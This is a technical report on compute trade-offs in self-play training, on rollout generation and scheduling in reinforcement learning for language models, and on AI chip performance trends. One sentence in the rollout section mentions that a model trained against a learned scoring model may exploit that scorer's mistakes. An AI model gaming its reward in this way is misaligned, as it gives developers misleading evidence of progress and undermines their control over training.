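Compute can also make a player stronger after training, through deeper searches during play. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training compute this extra search can replace in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, using about 500 hours on consumer GPUs. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved them at different stages of training to produce 2,800 agents, which played about 700 million matches.

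In Hex, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo among the best agents for each budget, until play was nearly perfect. Jones notes that an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of games, as it would if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. Such a contest gives exactly 400 Elo per tenfold increase, and *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses that rate as a yardstick for independent sampling. Hex is somewhat above it, and Connect Four and Pentago, at 220, are well below. Neumann and Gros don't know why their rate is so much lower than Jones's, but they point out that the games differ and that Jones made networks deeper as well as wider.

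Adding one row and one column to the Hex board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, and results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well. This suggests that extrapolation can work within one game, but it is little help in predicting results for Go from those for Connect Four.

On the 9 by 9 board, a tenfold increase in training compute cut the search compute needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, down to the point where the agent didn't search at all. If training uses *C* compute and all later play uses *U*, training ten times as much adds 9*C* and saves 14/15 of *U*, so it reduces total compute only if *U* is more than about 9.6 times *C*. At AlphaZero's match speed of 60,000 positions per second, repeating the 3.2 trillion evaluations of its chess training would take about 20 months, so the program would have to search for about 16 years before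 the extra training reduced total compute. With less play than that, extra training can still make sense if a clock limits each move.

A given Elo gain from training probably replaces much more search when the program already runs many searches per move, because further search then adds less strength. In Braun's chess program, going from 100 to 1,000 searches per move added about 470 Elo, but going from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137.

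### Training with almost no search

Designers also choose how many searches to run per move during training. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained networks without a tree search. Their program evaluates the position after each legal move and uses the best result as the training target. This takes at most 7 evaluations per position in Connect Four and 49 in Hex on a 7 by 7 board. The AlphaZero version they compared it with used between 32 and 512 searches.

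Perfect solvers exist for both games, so Boige and colleagues could check the networks against the correct answers. Their method learned more accurate values than AlphaZero did, and looking one move ahead with those values was competitive with AlphaZero's search. The method also trained stably on Othello and 9 by 9 Go. However, a deeper search still helped during play, and these games are much smaller than chess or full-size Go, so the result doesn't show that AlphaZero didn't need its 800 searches per move.

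Strehl (2026), in *PureTD*, got a similar result in backgammon. Strehl's 563,000-parameter network, with no look-ahead, beat the open-source program GNU Backgammon even when GNU looked one turn ahead, and it chose moves at least 3.5 times as fast. GNU uses three networks of about 30,000 weights each. GNU won when it looked two turns ahead, but then took at least 75 times as long as Strehl's network to choose a move. The programs also learned differently, so size may not explain all of the difference.

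Strehl also trained other sizes and measured their speed on a single CPU thread:

| Parameters | Result against the 563,000 network (points per 1,000 games) | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| 103,000 | −158 | 5.0 |
| 366,000 | −25 | 1.5 |
| 563,000 | – | 1 |
| 1,074,000 | +16 | 0.55 |

The two smallest networks had not finished improving, so the table probably exaggerates how much they lose by being small.

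### Starting small

If the best size grows with the compute spent so far, a single run should start with a small network and move to a larger one. Braun's chess run began with 12 blocks of 128 channels and switched to 14 blocks of 160 channels after 240,000 of its 408,500 training steps. The smaller network reduced the compute needed for each game while the program was still learning basic chess.

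When the smaller network's progress fell below 15 Elo per hour, the system began training the larger one from random weights on the same stored games, while the smaller one kept playing. The larger network could take over only after scoring at least 48% against the smaller one in two consecutive matches. Braun had first used training loss to decide when to switch, but the system then promoted a network about 270 Elo weaker than the one it replaced. The new network had trained for longer on the same stored positions, so its lower loss didn't mean it played better.

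A developer can avoid this period of catching up by adding neurons and layers while leaving the network's predictions almost unchanged. Strehl grew the backgammon network this way in six steps, starting from a single layer of 80 neurons. Braun tried it for a third, larger chess network, which matched the second but did not clearly surpass it in the limited time available. Growing a network plausibly saves compute, but neither experiment measured the saving by comparing it with starting at the final size on an equal budget.

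### A network 13 times smaller

Braun also trained small networks on games that a larger network had already played. One had 474,000 parameters, 13.2 times fewer than the larger network. With 64 searches each, it was 291 Elo weaker. The small network could do 186 searches in the time the larger one took for 64, only 2.9 times as many, and was still 166 Elo weaker. It matched the larger network at about 850 searches, which use about as much arithmetic as the larger network's 64.

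Even with 100,000 searches per move, a similar small network reached only 2,873 Elo, about the same as the 2,925 that Braun's full network reached with 1,000 searches. These networks learned from another network's games, so the experiments test which size to choose for play, not for a whole self-play run.

The small network needs one-thirteenth of the larger network's arithmetic, but Braun measured only a 2.9-fold gain in speed. The CPU's work on each search and the fixed delay in starting each layer don't shrink with the network, and narrow layers do less arithmetic per byte of data moved. The work that doesn't shrink would explain the whole shortfall if it took 29% of the time for each of the larger network's searches.

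The width of the layers also has to suit the GPU. Braun timed 12-block networks of different widths on one GPU, with batches of 512 positions. The table gives speeds relative to 128 channels:

| Channels | Expected from arithmetic | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.78 | 1.28 |
| 112 | 1.31 | 0.93 |
| 128 | 1 | 1 |
| 136 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 160 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The network with 112 channels does less arithmetic than the one with 128 but runs more slowly. Going from 128 to 136 channels reduces the speed by 42%, probably because the wider layers no longer divide evenly into the GPU's tiles.

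Batch size can change which of two networks runs faster. A network with 20 blocks of 128 channels was 36% faster than one with 14 blocks of 152 when each batch held 512 positions, but 27% slower with batches of 64. In a small batch, each layer does less arithmetic, so its fixed delay takes up a larger share of the running time, and the deeper network has more layers.

On Strehl's single CPU thread, by contrast, a network 5.5 times smaller ran 5.0 times as fast, because a CPU thread has far fewer arithmetic units to leave idle. Scaling laws that count operations therefore tend to underestimate the GPU time small networks need, and the best size for a fixed number of GPU-hours is probably somewhat larger than these laws predict.

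### How language-model pretraining differs

Pretraining a language model involves the same choice between model size and amount of data, but the text already exists, so the developer needs compute only to learn from it. In self-play, most of the compute goes to generating the positions that the network learns from.

Generating games increases the compute needed per position. This doesn't by itself change how the best network size grows with the compute budget, because total compute is still proportional to network size times data, but it does reduce the network size and data that a given budget allows. If an archive of equally good games already existed, a developer who would otherwise need 800 searches per move would use about 270 times less compute per position, and by the 0.62 law the best network for the same total compute would be about 30 times larger.

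The measured exponents overlap:

| Setting | Exponent for best size | Network for 10× compute | Data for 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 5.4× | 1.9× |
| Language models, later rule | 0.50 | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| Connect Four self-play | 0.62 | 4.2× | 2.4× |
| Oware self-play | 0.49 | 3.1× | 3.2× |
| Starpilot, single player | 0.44 | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Craftax, single player | 0.43 | 2.7× | 3.7× |

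The last two rows come from Zheng and colleagues, whose agents learned from their own play without search. The researchers measured network size in operations per observation instead of parameters, and they tested their laws on larger runs, which few such studies have done. The predicted best size at ten times the compute used for fitting was 31% too large in Starpilot, a shooting game, and 3% too large in Craftax, but neither error reduced the agents' strength much.

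The language-model exponent fell from 0.73 to 0.50 when later researchers improved the training settings, and Neumann and Gros expect that tuning could change theirs similarly. They name the number of searches per move as one of the settings most likely to matter. Pretraining has no equivalent, since spending more compute on reading an existing text can't improve the text. In self-play, a deeper search and a better network both improve the games, so the quality of the data depends on how the developer divides the budget.

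## How language models generate their own training data

Pretraining uses existing text, but developers now usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from its own attempts at tasks. As in self-play, the hardware has to generate the training data as well as train the model on it. AlphaZero needed hundreds of times as much arithmetic to play its games as to learn from them. A language model needs only two operations per parameter to generate a token, compared with six to learn from it, but generation still takes more than half the time in most measured runs because the chips spend most of that time reading from memory.

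### Rollouts, scores and updates

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe the training loop that most developers use:

1. The current model generates several rollouts for each task in a batch.
2. A checker scores them, for example by comparing a final answer with the correct one or by running a program's tests.
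3. The learner turns the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others. In a common method called GRPO, the advantage is the rollout's score minus the average for its task, divided by the standard deviation.
4. The learner makes the tokens in rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those in the others less likely. It then sends the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts.

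If two of eight rollouts solve a problem, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, although the rollouts took just as much computation.

The chips that generate rollouts do the same job as AlphaZero's actors, and rollouts, like games, can run independently of one another. A program that plays against itself always faces an opponent of about its own strength, but a language model usually has no opponent, and a fixed set of tasks becomes too easy as the model improves. The model usually doesn't use tree search either, so it learns from which of its attempts succeeded rather than from a search that improved on its choices.

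Scoring is also harder than in a game, because no rule determines whether an essay is good. This method therefore works best for mathematics problems with known answers and programs with tests. For other tasks, developers can use human preferences or a second model trained to give scores, though the first model may learn to exploit the second's mistakes.

### How many rollouts fit on a chip

A model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache. With each new token, every layer adds lists of numbers, called keys and values, to the rollout's cache.

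Take a model of 8 billion parameters built like Llama 3, with 32 layers. Each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each with 128 numbers of 2 bytes:

32 layers × 16 lists × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

A rollout of 8,192 tokens therefore needs 1.07 GB. An Ironwood chip has about 206 GB of HBM, and the weights take up 16 GB in a 16-bit format, which leaves 190 GB, enough for 177 rollouts. A model of 70 billion parameters with 80 such layers needs 140 GB for its weights and 2.68 GB per rollout, so the chip has room for only 24 rollouts.

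| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| Cache per rollout | 1.07 GB | 2.68 GB |
| Rollouts at once | 177 | 24 |
| Time to read weights and caches | 28 ms | 28 ms |
| Time for the arithmetic at peak speed | 1.2 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Highest possible utilisation | 4% | 5% |
| Tokens per second | 6,300 | 860 |

(These figures are for the moment when every rollout reaches its full length. Steps are faster before that, because the caches are smaller. The table also leaves out attention's own arithmetic, which would raise utilisation slightly.)

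Ironwood needs a batch of 316 examples to reach its peak speed, so a batch of 177 would allow 56% utilisation if the chip read only the weights. But with the smaller model, the caches make up 92% of the data the chip reads. With the larger model, the weights make up most of the data, but so few rollouts fit that each weight gets little use.

Splitting the larger model across several chips leaves more room for rollouts, because the chips store only one copy of the weights between them. Eight Ironwoods with one copy have room for 562 rollouts, or 70 per chip. They could generate up to 19,900 tokens per second, compared with 6,900 if each chip had its own copy. Communication delays between the chips would reduce that gain somewhat.

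A different model design can shrink the cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose main cache needs 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model. Several layers share stored keys and values, and the cache uses 4-bit numbers. Each layer also keeps a separate small cache for the most recent tokens. The main cache of an 8,192-token rollout takes up 7.3 MB, less than a hundredth of what the Llama-type model with 8 billion parameters needs. Memory capacity would then hardly limit the number of rollouts, although a model with 552 billion parameters still needs several chips for its weights.

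### Where the time goes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, cite earlier work in which generating rollouts took 50 to 80% of each training step. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% for ordinary answers and 58% for long chains of reasoning, and they cite other studies with shares from 70% to over 90%. Yang, Li and Wen (2026), in *CTRL*, found anything from 32 to 71% in runs where the GPUs took turns between generating and learning:

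| Model and task | GPUs | Average tokens per rollout | Generating | Learning | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, short programs | RTX 4090 | 70 | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| 8 billion, mathematics | RTX 4090 | 656 | 56% | 39% | 5% |
| 8 billion, mathematics | A800 | 658 | 71% | 19% | 10% |
| 14 billion, mathematics | H100 | 1,600 | 52% | 42% | 7% |
| 14 billion, long reasoning | H100 | 8,516 | 55% | 44% | 1% |
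| 8 billion, long reasoning | A800 | 9,405 | 70% | 28% | 1% |

Longer rollouts don't necessarily increase the share of time spent generating, because the learner also has to process more tokens. On the H100s, making rollouts five times as long raised the share only from 52% to 55%. The type of GPU and the number of rollouts per step seem to matter at least as much as rollout length.

The GPUs do little arithmetic while generating. On the H100s, the tensor cores were active 10% of the time during generation and 56% during learning.

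Uneven rollout lengths waste more time because, in a synchronous step, the learner waits for every rollout to finish. Hu and colleagues found that the longest 1% can be more than ten times as long as the median. In *BatchGen*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) examined production data from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and found that the longest output was 9.2 times as long as the 95th percentile. They estimate that existing software loses between 10 and 70% of the performance it could get from its GPUs because of such imbalance.

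In the H100 runs with long reasoning, rollouts averaged 8,516 tokens, and 13.8% reached the limit of 16,384. If finished rollouts are not replaced, batch slots are in use only 52% of the time. The runs lose less than 48% of their time, though, because steps get faster as the batch shrinks.

Adding chips can't shorten the longest rollout much, because the model has to generate its tokens one after another. Even running alone on an Ironwood chip, the 8-billion-parameter model would need at least 36 seconds to generate 16,384 tokens.

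Tools cause further delays. An agent that fixes software, for example, has to wait while its commands run. *MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the GPUs busy by letting other rollouts generate text during these waits. The system had originally allowed only as many rollouts to run as it could prepare environments for at once. Allowing more rollouts to run, without preparing more environments at once, increased throughput from 147 to 410 tokens per second.

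### Taking turns or working at the same time

In a synchronous schedule, all the chips generate rollouts, then all of them train the model on those rollouts. The rollouts always come from the latest weights, but the chips lose time waiting for long rollouts and switching between the two jobs.

In an asynchronous schedule, generation continues while the learner works, usually on separate chips. Finished rollouts go into a buffer, and the learner takes a batch when it is ready for one. Luo and colleagues reduced the time per step from 1,164 to 572 seconds this way, with the same number of rollouts in progress. Hu and colleagues report up to 2.12 times the throughput of synchronous training.

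An asynchronous system also has to decide what to do with rollouts that are unfinished when new weights arrive. It has three options:

- It can discard them, but then the model learns mostly from short rollouts.
- It can continue them with the new weights. The old cache no longer matches those weights, so the chip has to recompute it, and the finished rollout is a mixture of two models' choices.
- It can finish them with the old weights, as Hu and colleagues do. Some chips then have to keep running older versions of the model.

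Yang and colleagues run generation and learning on every GPU at the same time. Generation mostly uses memory bandwidth and learning mostly uses arithmetic, so the two interfere less than two copies of the same job would. On H100 GPUs, sharing raised the share of time the tensor cores were active from 10% to 51%.

Generation and training are hard to fit into GPU memory together. The training state of a 14-billion-parameter model, divided among four GPUs, takes up 55 GiB on each, which together with the other data leaves no room for a key-value cache. Yang and colleagues keep this state in the host server's memory and copy a few layers at a time to the GPU. The layers held on the GPU for training then take up only 5.4 GiB, which leaves 44.7 GiB for the cache.

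With the same learning software in each setup, sharing was 10 to 26% faster on mathematics than having the GPUs take turns. Compared with using separate groups of GPUs, sharing ranged from 41% faster to 1% slower on mathematics, and was 14% slower for small batches of short programs.

### The cost of older weights

Rollouts from an asynchronous schedule are often out of date by the time the learner uses them. The learner corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the older model that generated it. For example, a token whose probability has risen from 20% to 30% gets a weight of 1.5. Very large ratios would make training unstable, so the learner limits their effect. It can also discard rollouts that are more than a set number of updates old.

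Yang and colleagues measured how throughput changed with this limit, using the 14-billion-parameter model on four H100s:

| Oldest weights allowed | Taking turns (tokens/s) | Sharing each GPU (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 5,159 | 5,129 |
| 2 updates old | 6,157 | 7,303 |
| 4 updates old | 5,898 | 7,788 |

With sharing, allowing rollouts to be two updates old raised throughput by 42%. Raising the limit from two updates to four added only 7%, because learning already took up almost the whole step. A developer therefore has little reason to accept much older data to keep these chips busy.

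Tokens per second don't measure how much the model learns from each token. Hu and colleagues report that their asynchronous runs converged as well as synchronous ones, but such results are hard to compare. Gholipour and colleagues reviewed 80 methods for making rollouts more efficient, and only 12 reported reductions in both the resources used to run rollouts and the amount of rollout work needed for learning.

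A similar mismatch can occur even with identical weights. The generation software and the training software add numbers in different orders, so rounding gives them slightly different probabilities for the same token. In *Miles v0.1*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made these probabilities match exactly for some small models, but this slowed generation.

### Dividing eight GPUs

When generation and learning use separate chips, the slower group sets the pace:

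throughput = the smaller of generation speed and learning speed

Suppose one GPU can generate 2 rollouts per second if it always has enough of them in progress, and one GPU can learn from 2.25 per second. Eight GPUs then give these results:

| Generating | Learning | Rollouts generated per second | Rollouts the learner can use per second | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 11.25 | 6 |
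| 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The best division is four GPUs generating rollouts and four training on them, which processes 8 rollouts per second. But if all eight alternated between the two tasks without losing any time, they would generate 720 rollouts in 45 seconds and train on them in 40, or about 8.5 per second. Dividing the GPUs adds no computing power, so it helps only by avoiding the time lost in switching between tasks, which has to exceed 5 seconds per batch in this example. If switching took 15 seconds per batch, alternating would process 7.2 rollouts per second and the four-and-four division would be 11% faster.

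Yang and colleagues also found that splitting eight H100s four and four gave 29% more throughput than splitting them six and two, and that sharing every GPU gave another 10%.

The best division of chips between generation and learning can change during training. The average response of Luo and colleagues' agent grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens in 60 steps of training on software bugs. With that growth, the Ironwood from the earlier example would have room for only 43 rollouts of the 8-billion-parameter model, down from 111. Each rollout would also need 2.5 times as many tokens, so the chip would take more than six times as long to generate the same number of rollouts. The learner's work per rollout would grow only about 2.5 times, or somewhat more when attention is included. A developer who had divided the chips well at the start would later need to move many of them to generation.

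According to *Miles v0.1*, an empty queue in the buffer means that generation is too slow, and a full one means that learning is too slow. The paper's main example is a model of 744 billion parameters on 64 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, with 32 for generation and 32 for learning. The median step took 263 seconds for 64 rollouts. Each learning GPU's share of the optimizer state was about 279 GB, too much for its own memory, so the system stored it on the servers' disks.

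### TPU 8i and its later variants

Google designed TPU 8i for generating rollouts and running finished models, and TPU 8t for large training runs. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, says that both chips can run various workloads, but each is more efficient at the work it was designed for.

The table gives specifications from Gupta and Mugazambi, followed by the results of the same cache calculation as for Ironwood, with 16-bit weights and 8,192-token rollouts:

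| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, 4-bit (TFLOP/s) | 12,600 | 10,100 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| On-chip memory (MB) | 128 | 384 |
| Rollouts at once, 8 billion parameters | 186 | 253 |
| Tokens per second, 8 billion parameters | 5,600 | 7,600 |
| Rollouts at once, 70 billion parameters | 28 | 55 |
| Tokens per second, 70 billion parameters | 850 | 1,640 |

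By this estimate, TPU 8i generates about a third more tokens than TPU 8t with the smaller model and almost twice as many with the larger one, despite its lower peak speed. The larger model gains more because its weights fill most of TPU 8t's memory, so TPU 8i's extra 72 GB nearly doubles the space left for caches.

The larger on-chip memory lets the chip keep some of the cache next to its arithmetic units. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) says that an agent's short-term memory can stay entirely on the chip, but whether it fits depends on the model. One 8,192-token rollout of the 8-billion-parameter model needs 1.07 GB, almost three times the on-chip memory of a TPU 8i. About 50 rollouts of that length would fit if the model's main cache were as small as that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

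TPU 8i uses a network called Boardfly to shorten the routes between its chips. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message to the farthest chip travels halfway round a ring in each dimension, which takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. In Boardfly, each board holds four chips, eight boards linked directly to one another form a group, and optical switches connect up to 36 groups. A message between any two of 1,024 active chips takes at most 7 hops.

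Fewer hops reduce the fixed delays that slow generation across many chips. Google says Boardfly reduces latency by up to 50% for workloads with a lot of communication. TPU 8i also has a dedicated circuit for combining results from its cores, which makes that step up to five times as fast.

In November 2026, Google announced two more variants (Vahdat, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, 2026). TPU 8tx combines the silicon of TPU 8t with the Boardfly network and hardware protection for confidential data. Kumari writes in *Google expands 8th Gen Tensor series with agents workload-focused AI chips* that organisations can run agents and train them by reinforcement learning on the same system, without moving sensitive data to another cluster.

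TPU 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips in one package, with twice the computing power, on-chip memory and HBM bandwidth of a single chip. Its HBM capacity is only a third larger, at 384 GB, according to ITmedia's *「AIインフラは地殻変動」 Googleが第8世代TPU発表からわずか半年で強化版を投入する理由* (2026). The package can therefore read its entire memory in 22 milliseconds instead of 33, which makes each rollout faster, but it has room for fewer rollouts than two separate chips. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* contrasts this with Nvidia's LPX, which adds a second type of chip for generating tokens.

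In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon", so customers had little chance to test these specifications.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

Cerebras and Groq keep all the weights in on-chip memory. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer. Its WSE-3 has 44 GB of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 21 million GB/s, almost 3,000 times that of Ironwood's HBM. The WSE-3 could read the 16 GB of weights in the 8-billion-parameter model in less than a microsecond. Memory bandwidth would then no longer limit how fast it generates text for a single user, though the layers would still have to run one after another.

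These processors have less memory capacity. After loading the same model, a WSE-3 has room for the caches of only 26 rollouts of 8,192 tokens, compared with 177 on an Ironwood, and the 70-billion-parameter model needs four wafers for its weights alone. Groq's first chip has only 230 MB of on-chip memory, so the smaller model would need about 70 chips and the larger about 610 before storing any caches. Shorter number formats or smaller caches would reduce the number of chips needed.

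Such processors are therefore most attractive when a few answers are needed quickly, while chips with HBM can run many more rollouts at once. In principle, a developer could use both and send the fast processors the few long rollouts that would otherwise delay a training step.

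## How fast AI processors are improving

The speed of a single AI chip has grown by about a third per year, while the combined speed of all the world's AI chips has more than tripled each year since 2022. Most of the difference comes from companies buying far more chips.

### Five measures

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one chip, 16-bit | 36% | 2.3 years |
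| Speed per watt | 40% | 2 years |
| Speed per dollar | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Speed of the leading linked systems | 150% | 9 months |
| Speed of all AI chips together | 230% | 7 months |

These rates all come from Epoch AI, but from different datasets and periods. The first comes from its hardware data. The second, from Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, predates Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

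A chip can improve on one measure but not on others. If a manufacturer puts two chips in one package and doubles the price, the package is twice as fast, but speed per dollar and per watt stay the same. Systems of linked chips also get faster when a company connects more chips. Epoch AI found that the leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times as fast each year, but their cost doubled every 13 months, so their speed per dollar rose by only about a third per year.

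The total stock of AI computing power grew about 3.3-fold per year, according to Epoch AI, mostly because spending rose. In Epoch's sales data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. In the last year of that period, however, performance per dollar rose faster than spending, by 80% compared with 56%.

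Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Over short periods, this growth can come more from selling more chips than from improving them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their total computing power was double that of the second-quarter shipments, so average speed per chip rose by about 20%.

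### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the price-performance of AI chips rose by 49% per year from 2023 to 2025, based on a fitted trend with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. For each quarter, it divided the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars, so a widely sold chip counts for more than a better one that few people bought.

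Performance per dollar rose by only 6% per year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100 and its close relative, the H200. From then until late 2025, it roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The fitted trend is steep because nearly all the growth came in this later period. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% per year.

Epoch AI compares chips that use different number formats by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format. Ironwood's score is the same in 16-bit arithmetic (2,307 × 16 = 36,912) and 8-bit arithmetic (4,614 × 8 = 36,912), because in 8-bit it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

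This adjustment removes only part of the effect of shorter formats. Nvidia's GB300 has a dense peak of about 15,000 TFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic and 2,500 in 16-bit, which gives scores of 60,000 and 40,000. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016, which fits only the higher score. The older GB200 scores about 40,000 in either format, so the GB300's advantage over it helps only jobs that run in 4 bits. The GB300 made up more than half of spending at the end of 2025, so scoring it on its 16-bit speed would lower growth between the first and last quarters from 40% per year to about 30%.

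Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI prices those chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. For Nvidia's chips it uses the price to customers, which includes Nvidia's much larger profit margin. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 4.4 times as much. An outside buyer would probably pay considerably more for a TPU than the price in the data. This difference in pricing has little effect on the average, since these two chips made up only 5% of spending in the last quarter.

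Margins also affect the trend. If Nvidia cut its prices, performance per dollar would rise without any change in the hardware.

Two other estimates from Epoch AI give slower growth:

| Estimate | Growth per year | Chips | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 estimate | 49% | 24 accelerators, weighted by spending | chip or module |
| Leading data-centre GPUs | 37% | each new leading GPU | one eighth of an eight-GPU server |
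| 2022 study | 33% | 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, each counted once | GPU |

Epoch AI's 37% estimate covers the server and the links between its GPUs as well as the chips. If those other parts improve more slowly than the chips, they lower the growth rate. The estimate also uses release prices and adjusts for inflation with a producer price index rather than a consumer price index.

The 2022 study by Epoch AI measured speed in 32-bit arithmetic, which misses most of the gain from tensor cores and would also miss most of the recent progress. Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300, does 80 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, only 1.2 times the H200's 67, but its bit-adjusted score is 3.8 times as high. The study also covered many GPUs that people rarely used for AI. For the 26 that researchers commonly used in machine learning, growth was 40% per year, though part of that may reflect a shift towards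 better GPUs.

According to the 2022 study, a doubling time below two years was implausible, but the 2026 estimate is 1.7 years. Progress may have sped up, but the evidence is weak because the new estimate covers only three years, one of which included a major new generation of chips, and its interval includes growth of 37% per year. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100. Over nine years, that is 49% per year, so Nvidia's best data-centre chips may have improved at about this rate all along.

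### Where the TPU's growth came from

Google's training TPUs allow a more detailed breakdown. The growth figures below come from Jouppi and colleagues, and the yearly rates follow from them:

| From TPU v2 (2017) to Ironwood (2025) | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Peak per chip, 16-bit | 50-fold | 63% |
| Peak per chip, shortest format | 100-fold | 78% |
| Chips per pod | 36-fold | 57% |
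| Peak per pod | 3,600-fold | 178% |
| HBM capacity per chip | 12-fold | 36% |
| HBM bandwidth per chip | 10-fold | 34% |
| Peak per watt | 29-fold | 53% |
| Power per pod | 123-fold | 82% |

The pod's peak speed increased 3,600-fold in eight years, or about 2.8-fold each year. Jouppi and colleagues give the yearly growth as nearly 100%, which must be a mistake, since doubling every year for eight years gives only a 256-fold increase.

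Peak speed per chip rose tenfold in the six years from TPU v2 to TPU v5p, then tenfold again in the two years to Ironwood. Growth averaged 78% per year over the whole period, but only 47% per year up to TPU v5p.

The 100-fold increase per chip can be divided roughly into three parts:

1. Ironwood's peak is for 8-bit numbers and TPU v2's is for 16-bit numbers. This accounts for a factor of 2.
2. Power per pod rose 123-fold and the number of chips 36-fold, so each chip uses about 3.4 times as much power. That power runs more silicon, including a second compute die (a separate piece of silicon) in each package, and possibly a faster clock.
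3. The remaining factor of about 15 comes from using less energy per operation at the same precision, thanks to better manufacturing and better circuit design.

This assumes that the chips' share of the pod's power stayed about the same. The effects of manufacturing and design are harder to separate. TPU v2 used a 16-nanometre manufacturing process, and later chips used finer ones that fit more arithmetic units into the same area and need less energy for each operation. Jouppi and colleagues say that TPUs have overcome the "accelerator wall", the argument that after the first few generations a specialised chip owes most of its gains to better manufacturing. Their figures support this for whole pods, since linking 36 times as many chips doesn't depend on finer transistors, but they don't settle whether better manufacturing accounts for most of a single chip's gains.

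Performance on real jobs may improve less than peak speed. From TPU v5p to Ironwood, peak speed per watt rose 5.6-fold, but carbon emissions from electricity per useful operation fell only 3.7-fold. The emissions figure is based on measured performance and power use. One likely reason is that only some jobs use 8-bit arithmetic, which TPU v5p ran no faster than 16-bit.

### Memory and packaging

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, and it is also the largest component cost. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, stayed at 13 to 14%.

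Memory bandwidth's lag behind computing power may have eased recently. Epoch AI found that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold per year, compared with 3.3-fold for total computing power, although the two estimates may not cover the same chips. In the year to November 2026, Epoch AI's measure of capacity for running AI agents, which takes memory and links between chips into account, grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

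The supply of parts has limited production at least as much as chip design has. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025 was advanced packaging, which places the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does nearly all of this work. As TSMC expanded, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the bottleneck. Its three makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have sold almost all they can produce, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

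Advanced logic chips have been easier to get than memory or packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. They could get more logic by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, whereas more memory and packaging required new factories. Logic is becoming harder to get as AI chips such as Rubin move to TSMC's newest processes and use a larger share of their capacity.

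### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects parts and electricity to limit growth. In its November 2026 outlook, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the IEA projects that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. The IEA also tracks 93 large AI data centres whose capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts and should reach about 50 gigawatts when they are finished.

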